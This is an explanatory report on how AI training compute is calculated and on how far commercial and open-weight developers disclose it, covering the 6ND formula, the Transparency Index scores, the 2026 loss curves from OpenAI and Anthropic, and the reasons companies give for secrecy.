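# Public disclosure of AI training compute: what commercial and open-source developers report, and what compulsory reporting can do

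## What is training compute, and how is it calculated?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Repeating this over trillions of words takes very many multiplications and additions, and the total has become a standard measure of the size of a training effort. It tracks the cost of training and, more loosely, the finished model's capabilities. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have therefore set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute has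 grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a different unit that measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and Heim and Koessler calculate that a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Chips run faster when they work with shorter, less precise numbers, but an operation counts the same at any precision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should calculate training compute for EU law, use this rule, as does Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models.

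A developer discloses its training compute when it publishes the figure, and reports it when it gives the figure to a regulator, which may keep it confidential. An estimate is a figure that outsiders work out from incomplete information. A developer can report its training compute without disclosing it, and an estimate can circulate for years about a model whose developer has done neither.

How much outsiders can work out depends partly on how the developer releases the model. They can use a proprietary model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. They can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but the developer may withhold other information. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its parameters, its training code and either its training data or a detailed account of that data. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, is open-weight. Meta's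 *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, describes the pretraining data only as publicly available material from the internet. It also sets out a custom licence that requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. EU law uses "open-source" more loosely. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models require a free licence, no monetisation, and public parameters, architecture and usage information, but not publication of the training data.

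### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Many developers now add a middle stage, midtraining, on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data, often with much longer documents. Post-training then shapes skills and behaviour. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The final training run is the run that produced the released model, excluding earlier experiments and failed runs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Reflection pretrained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, midtrained it in two stages, and then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500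 chips, which produced more than 100 million attempts. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Those proportions are not a reliable guide to newer models, given reinforcement learning runs as large as Beam's.

### Counting the operations

Researchers usually calculate training compute by counting operations from the model's design. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how performance improves with size, set out the arithmetic they still use.

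In the forward pass, the model processes tokens to make a prediction. For one parameter and one token, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP (one multiplication and one addition).

The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. It starts from the error in the prediction and moves back through the model's layers. At each layer the computer needs two results: how the error depends on that layer's parameters, which determines the adjustment, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the calculation for the preceding layer requires. Each of these takes about as much work as the forward pass, as OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), notes. The backward pass therefore costs 4 FLOP, and the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

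C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A token counts each time it goes through the model. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 164 passes through 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion and C is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups called "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them. Parameters that don't process a token add nothing to the count, so N has to be the number of parameters active per token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 23.4 billion by 23.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pretraining. Using the total parameter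 count by mistake would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, which is 21 times too high and well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission's version of the formula does use the total number of parameters, but it applies only to dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

The formula also leaves out some computation, and the largest omission in pretraining is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. These comparisons involve no parameters of their own, so 6 × N doesn't count them, and the compute they need per token grows with the length of the text. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, gives this extra compute per token as 6 × S × d × L, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and L is the number of layers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest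 model of its family, d is 16,384 and L is 126. Attention therefore adds about 4% to the 6 × N figure for texts of 8,192 tokens, and about two thirds for texts of 131,072 tokens, which Meta used late in pretraining.

NVIDIA's full count for the same model at 8,192 tokens is 9% above 6 × N, rather than 4%. Most of the difference arises because NVIDIA counts comparisons between all pairs of tokens, while *CWM* counts only the half that the model needs. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb is that attention is small enough to ignore when the model's width is well above one twelfth of the text length. The European Commission repeats this rule in a footnote but wrongly replaces the width with the number of parameters. Almost every language model passes that test, so it doesn't show when a text is long enough for attention to matter.

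The formula 6 × N × D fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model has to generate text before it can train on it. Generation takes only forward passes, which use about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token that the model generates and then trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, for a total of 10 FLOP. The formula would miss a quarter of the compute in the first case and 40% in the second.

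The formula is still usually accurate to within several per cent for pretraining, but comparisons can mislead when the figures cover different training stages. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, plots 6 × N × D figures for its own model and several others, taking the inputs for the others from public reports and model cards. In the notes to the chart, it describes the figures as "an estimate, not a measured total" and cautions that the training stages they cover differ between models. The figure for its own model excludes reinforcement learning. People disagree about which stages a figure should include.

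### Measuring from the hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020 that took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The peak depends on the number format. Nvidia lists its H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format introduces an error of a factor of two, apart from any error in the assumed utilisation.

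Utilisation falls well below 1 partly because arithmetic units stand idle when fetching numbers from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) describes how utilisation drops in that case even though the chip looks busy. Large models also do not fit on one chip, so developers split them over many. These chips must exchange results over a network and wait for one another, and a single slow chip can delay thousands.

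Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in training on long texts. When a developer does not publish its utilisation, outsiders have to assume a value, and any error in that value causes a proportional error in the compute estimate. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information.

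Some training runs also discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) uses separate measures of utilisation with and without these repeated operations. The European Commission lets developers leave them out of their compute count.

### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

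Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every parameter counts. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the same figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match does less to confirm the estimate than an independent measurement would.

A more independent check uses the hardware. Meta lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for this model. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds per hour and a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 41% utilisation, the total is 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost a fifth above the published 3.8 × 10²⁵. Overall utilisation would have to be about 35% to match the published figure.

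Lost time can explain part of the gap. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining, and chips can accumulate hours while a job restarts, although Meta kept effective training time above 90%. The model card also does not separate the chip-hours used for pretraining from those used in later stages. The two methods still agree to within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows developers.

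### A scale for the numbers

Each step in the table below is a tenfold increase. The times assume 16,384 H100 chips running without interruption at 41% utilisation. The figures for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and the one for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data. The lower EU threshold comes from a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

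| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16,384 H100s | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 4 hours | EU presumes a model to be general-purpose above this level; GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁴ | 42 hours | Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴, PaLM 2.5 × 10²⁴, Beam's pretraining 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 17 days | EU presumes systemic risk above this level; Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 6 months | Threshold in US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 |
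| 10²⁷ | almost 5 years | About 26 times Llama 3.1 405B |

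## Which companies publish their training compute?

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Google published the training compute of their largest language models, or enough detail to calculate it. OpenAI stopped in March 2023 with GPT-4, and Google soon followed. The fullest recent survey covered 13 companies in 2025. Of these, only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed the compute of the final training run behind their main model.

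### Published figures before GPT-4

OpenAI's researchers listed the training compute, parameters and training tokens of each model they had trained in an appendix to their 2020 paper on GPT-3. The figure for GPT-3 itself was 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which readers could check against the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

DeepMind, then a separate laboratory within Google's parent company, was just as open about Gopher, its largest language model of 2021. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021) put Gopher's training compute at about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A few months later, another DeepMind paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), examined how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Its experiment depended on knowing Gopher's training compute, which it took as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind used about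 the same amount to train a new model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as many training tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests.

Google's paper on PaLM (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) went further. It reported the number of chips (6,144 of Google's own TPU v4) and a utilisation of 46%, as well as the numbers of parameters and tokens, so outsiders could also check the total compute using the hardware figures.

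| Model | Developer, date | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D (FLOP) | Published training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind, December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) |
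| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | none given | none given | cannot be calculated | none given |

DeepMind's two figures for Gopher differ by about 10%, and both are higher than the formula's result. Published figures depend somewhat on what the developer counted.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training compute, for reasons of competition and safety. It did include a chart of training compute against prediction error for GPT-4 and a series of much smaller models, some trained with less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI had used the smaller models to predict how well GPT-4 would do. The chart gives each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers had no absolute figure for any of them.

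In 2022 Google published PaLM's parameter count, training tokens, chips and utilisation, but in May 2023 it withheld the size of the model's successor, PaLM 2. Some developers still disclosed compute after that. Meta published a figure for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and Reflection gave enough detail in 2026 for anyone to calculate Beam's pretraining compute.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

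Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT have tracked disclosure since 2023 through the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company on 100 indicators worth one point each. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition. The team defines the indicators, selects the companies, gathers what each has disclosed about its flagship model, scores the disclosures, and discusses the scores with the company. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind the Index, lists the flagship models, which include OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4.

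Nine of the 2025 indicators concern compute. Two of them ask for an amount of computation: how much the final training run used, and how much the developer used in total, with experiments included. The other seven ask about:

- the duration of the final run
- the type and amount of hardware
- the provider of the hardware
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- the division of compute among the company's teams

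A company could therefore earn seven of the nine points without publishing a single figure in FLOP.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, earned four of the nine compute points (44%), but not the one for the compute of the final training run. The Index assessed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the earlier DeepSeek-V3. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek gave 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. This figure leaves out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, but outsiders can calculate far less for most proprietary models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic model information, a category that includes model size. Without a parameter count, outsiders can't use 6 × N × D even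 if they know how much text the model was trained on.

#### How the scores changed

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the team collected what ten companies had already made public, but in 2024 it asked companies to submit their own reports, and 14 did. These companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. According to Wan and colleagues, most of it was in three areas, including compute, where several companies disclosed their FLOP and hardware for the first time. Some developers seem to have been silent about compute mainly because nobody had asked them in a way they felt obliged to answer.

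The 17-point fall in 2025 is not a like-for-like comparison, because the team rewrote the indicators for the first time, made several of them stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Four low-scoring companies were new to the Index: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The nine companies scored in both years averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about six points. Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, submitted their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the team had to assemble the information itself. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so some of Mistral's 37-point drop may be due to the lack of a report rather than to greater secrecy. That doesn't explain the drops of 29 points for Meta and 14 for OpenAI, which both submitted reports.

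Comparisons between years are safer for compute than for the total score, because Wan and colleagues made few changes to the compute indicators beyond drawing a clearer line between the final run and the development work around it. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and an estimate of carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these but still had one of the three highest total scores, so even a company that is open about most things may not disclose its compute.

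IBM scored 95, the highest total in the Index's history. On average, the companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, compute and other resources used to build their models. Four companies are too few to show that selling to businesses makes a company disclose more, and Amazon's total was slightly below the overall average.

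### Two checks from outside the Index

The Index gives every company the same weight, however many people use its models. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni et al., 2025), a study of what developers disclose about environmental impact, instead weights models by use. Its usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the language-model use it measured was on models with no environmental disclosure.

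The study is about energy and emissions, but its definition of disclosure makes it relevant to compute. Luccioni and colleagues counted a model as indirectly disclosed if its developer had released its training compute or its parameters, since outsiders can estimate energy use from either. The 84% is therefore the share of use that went to models with neither. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the public. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps, and including them would probably raise it.

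A 2026 German review of 39 models for the public sector used a different method and found a similarly low rate of disclosure, averaging 11.5% for compute and energy. Because that average combines the two subjects, it doesn't show how many of the 39 models have a published compute figure. But the review covers three times as many models as the 2025 Index, so the Index's low result is unlikely to be due to an unusually secretive sample.

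### What OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

In late 2026, both companies released the kind of internal data developers rarely share. The main item was pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. The tester takes text that the model has not seen in training and, at each position, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

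OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was the first to publish a company's curve, on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed that developers use loss to set common limits, which each would cross only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

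#### OpenAI's curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed set of text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

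Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the earlier, slower period as evidence that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden change in slope might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI describes the test data as small.

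#### Anthropic's curve

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 listed the loss values from Anthropic's charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The first is 0.313, for Claude 1 in March 2023. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 2024 and early 2025, all have a loss of 0.279. In 2026 the loss falls from 0.250 in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

Anthropic also included three unreleased models. The latest, from November, has a loss of 0.225, and Kaplan confirmed that it was the strongest model in use inside the company. Pachocki included an unreleased OpenAI model, at 0.732. Both curves therefore show how far each company's private models are ahead of what the public can use.

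Kaplan presented the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
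| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which happens after OpenAI measures loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but a lower capability score. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so small differences between the two companies' capability scores mean little. This problem doesn't affect comparisons within each company.

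#### Can a reader work out training compute from loss?

Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart but wrote that he would "still love to see the same plot with training FLOPs". OpenAI plotted loss against time, and readers cannot work out the training compute from the curve.

The 2022 Chinchilla paper shows why. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an equation for loss to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

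L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that training can't remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. The equation gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The two models took about the same training compute, so the difference comes entirely from how DeepMind divided that compute between parameters and tokens. The equation also implies that developers can reach any given loss with quite different amounts of compute.

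A reader could still try to estimate the increase in compute from the finding of Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.05. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about 36 times as much compute, or 87 times as much with an exponent of 0.04. Both estimates also assume that OpenAI's data and training methods did not improve between 2023 and 2026, which is certainly false, and better methods widen the range further. According to 机器之心, Kaplan now holds that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and Anthropic said alongside his article that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

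A developer could make its curve far more informative by adding compute figures for a few of the points. Outsiders could then separate the gains from using more compute from the gains from better methods. OpenAI's GPT-4 chart showed the relative compute of each model and lacked only an absolute figure for one of them. The 2026 curve shows neither relative nor absolute compute.

#### Why the two curves cannot be compared

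GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Fable 5.2 a loss of 0.237, but the gap isn't evidence of which company is better at pretraining, because loss depends on the text as much as on the model. Computer code full of repeated names and fixed syntax is easier to predict than a novel, and one company's codebase may be easier to predict than another's. OpenAI's test text is private, so Anthropic can't run its models on it.

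Losses per token are also hard to compare between developers, because their tokenizers cut text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms for the whole passage add up to 400 for each. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 500 tokens and the other's cuts it into 400, their losses are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the discrepancy. Even OpenAI's own curve may have this problem, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. If GPT-4o's tokens are longer, an uncorrected chart would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

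Kaplan adds that a developer can change a model's loss without changing the finished product. For example, the loss depends on how quickly the developer lowers the learning rate near the end of pretraining, and on whether it adds a second training objective alongside next-token prediction. Customers never see the loss, so a company that wanted to stay under a limit could let the loss get worse with almost no downside.

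A fair comparison would need the same text for every model, loss per character rather than per token, and some assurance that none of the models had trained on the text. Published text is a poor choice because it may already be in a model's training data. Outside evaluators could supply new text if the companies gave them access to versions of the models from before post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to host independent evaluators, though not specifically for this purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the losses are useful even without a common test, because the changes between a company's successive models matter most at this stage.

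#### Anthropic's division of compute

In September 2026, two months before the loss curves, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research done by AI took about 12%.

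These are shares of a total that Anthropic did not publish. Readers can infer that research by AI used about twice as much compute as safety work that week, but not how much either used or how much compute went into training any particular model. The shares are closest to the ninth compute indicator in the Transparency Index, which covers how a company divides compute among its teams. A single week may also be unrepresentative, since a large training run that started or finished during it could change all the percentages.

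Repeated figures would be more useful. If the share for research by AI rose from 12% to 40% over a year, outsiders would learn something about the pace of automation that they could not learn from a finished model's training compute. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data and to have them monitor such measurements, so outsiders may eventually be able to check the percentages.

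## Why do most commercial developers keep the figure secret?

Companies that have explained why they keep training compute secret mostly cite competition, and OpenAI has also cited safety. Outsiders suspect other motives, such as concern about legal thresholds and copyright lawsuits, but there is little evidence for these. The competitive motive is real, although a rival would learn fairly little from the total compute figure alone.

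### What companies have said

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains in one sentence why the company withheld technical details, including training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". OpenAI gave the same reasons for every detail it withheld and did not explain how either applied to training compute in particular. It planned to share further details with selected outsiders, who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

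According to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the main initial reason for not open-sourcing GPT-4 was to stay ahead of competitors. He also thought that AI would eventually become so powerful that open-sourcing it would be unwise. These were reasons for not releasing a model, and publishing a training compute figure is a much smaller step.

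Anthropic has given a similar reason for withholding other technical evidence. In autumn 2026 it let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing it had a downside.

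### What a competitor could learn

#### The amount of training data

A rival that knows a model's training compute (C) and number of parameters (N) can use the formula C ≈ 6ND to estimate the number of training tokens, D ≈ C / (6N). If it knows only C, it has to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters. The table shows what a published total of 10²⁶ FLOP would imply for a range of ratios.

| Tokens per parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens |
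|---|---|---|
| 20 (DeepMind's ratio for Chinchilla) | 913 billion | 18 trillion |
| 60 | 527 billion | 32 trillion |
| 120 | 373 billion | 45 trillion |

The total therefore narrows the possible combinations of model size and training data but doesn't identify the right one. For GPT-4, outsiders had no published total. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied published scaling laws to a guess at the model's size and estimated about 28 trillion training tokens, 20 times the largest dataset any developer had reported at the time. With a published total, outsiders could have checked immediately whether that combination of size and data was plausible.

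Even a rough upper limit on training compute can change an outsider's estimates of a model's size and training data. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion on the forum LessWrong of Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, used the statement to revise his estimates for the Claude Opus 4 series. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which works out to 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now guessed 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

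Nesov also had to reconcile the smaller model with what he believed about Anthropic's profit margins. A smaller model costs less to run, so he lowered his estimate of Anthropic's use of the chips' capacity from 60–70% to about 40%. All of this is guesswork, and Anthropic did not specify which models fell below 10²⁶. But a rival laboratory could make the same estimates with much less guesswork by using its own training records and running costs.

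#### Training efficiency

Benchmark scores are public, so if a company also published its training compute, a rival could compare the two to see how efficiently the company trains. Suppose the rival would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the company's scores with its own methods, and the company reports using 10²⁶. The rival then knows that a roughly threefold improvement is possible. It still doesn't know whether the improvement came from better data, a better design or better reinforcement learning, but it has a reason to spend more on finding out and less on chips.

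IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than most of its competitors but acknowledges that Anthropic can't see their data. Secrecy therefore hides a company's advantages from others and also stops the company from confirming them.

OpenAI had another reason to withhold the figure for GPT-4. Its technical report charts the performance of its models against relative compute, so one absolute figure would have let readers convert the whole chart and see how quickly the models improved as OpenAI used more compute.

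#### Costs and margins

A rival can work out the cost of a training run by dividing its compute by the chips' actual speed and multiplying by the price of chip time. At 40% utilisation on Nvidia's H100, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

Margins depend more on the cost of running the finished model, which grows with its active parameters. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 450 billion active parameters needs 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to read a million tokens, which costs about $1.30 on the same assumptions. With 650 billion active parameters, it would cost about $1.80. A rival can compare such a figure with the published price only if it has a good estimate of the model's size. Generating text also usually uses chips less efficiently than reading it.

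Much of the financial information is becoming public anyway. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A $140 million training run would be less than 2% of the compute spending for the first half of 2026. Publishing the compute of one final training run would therefore tell rivals little more about Anthropic's overall costs, though it would help them work out the economics of a particular model.

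#### How much secrecy protects

A published total would often just confirm or correct a number that competitors already had. They can make their own estimates from chip purchases, prices and how fast a model responds, and researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers. Kaplan and McCandlish, for example, both worked on OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws before they helped found Anthropic. Nobody outside the companies knows how often departing staff pass on compute figures, which their contracts normally forbid.

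The figure would also lose value with age. Yet OpenAI's 2026 loss chart left out GPT-4's compute, even though the model was by then more than three years old. OpenAI may want to hide how fast its training methods have improved, or it may have left the figure out from habit.

IBM and Writer publish the compute used in their final training runs and still compete for business customers, which weakens any claim that disclosure would ruin a developer's business. Their example is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google, whose rivals would learn how much compute it takes to build the strongest models.

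### Does a single total endanger safety?

A developer who wants to copy a model needs its parameters, or else the data, training code and expertise to build something similar, and the training compute figure provides none of these. OpenAI's safety argument is much stronger for the other details it withheld, such as the training method.

A published total does tell a would-be imitator how much compute to plan for. A government that knows a frontier model took 10²⁶ FLOP can work out that 16,384 H100s would need about six months, and may decide that this is within reach. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worried about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough if frontier models take less compute than the planners assumed. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than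 expected and that a negotiated pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that newer methods might reduce this to 10²⁶.

But the people who design such agreements need the same information. If they overestimate the compute used to train dangerous models, they will monitor only the largest clusters and miss some of the projects that worry them. An imitator with capable researchers and enough chips can find out how much compute is needed by trying to train a model, but an official usually cannot.

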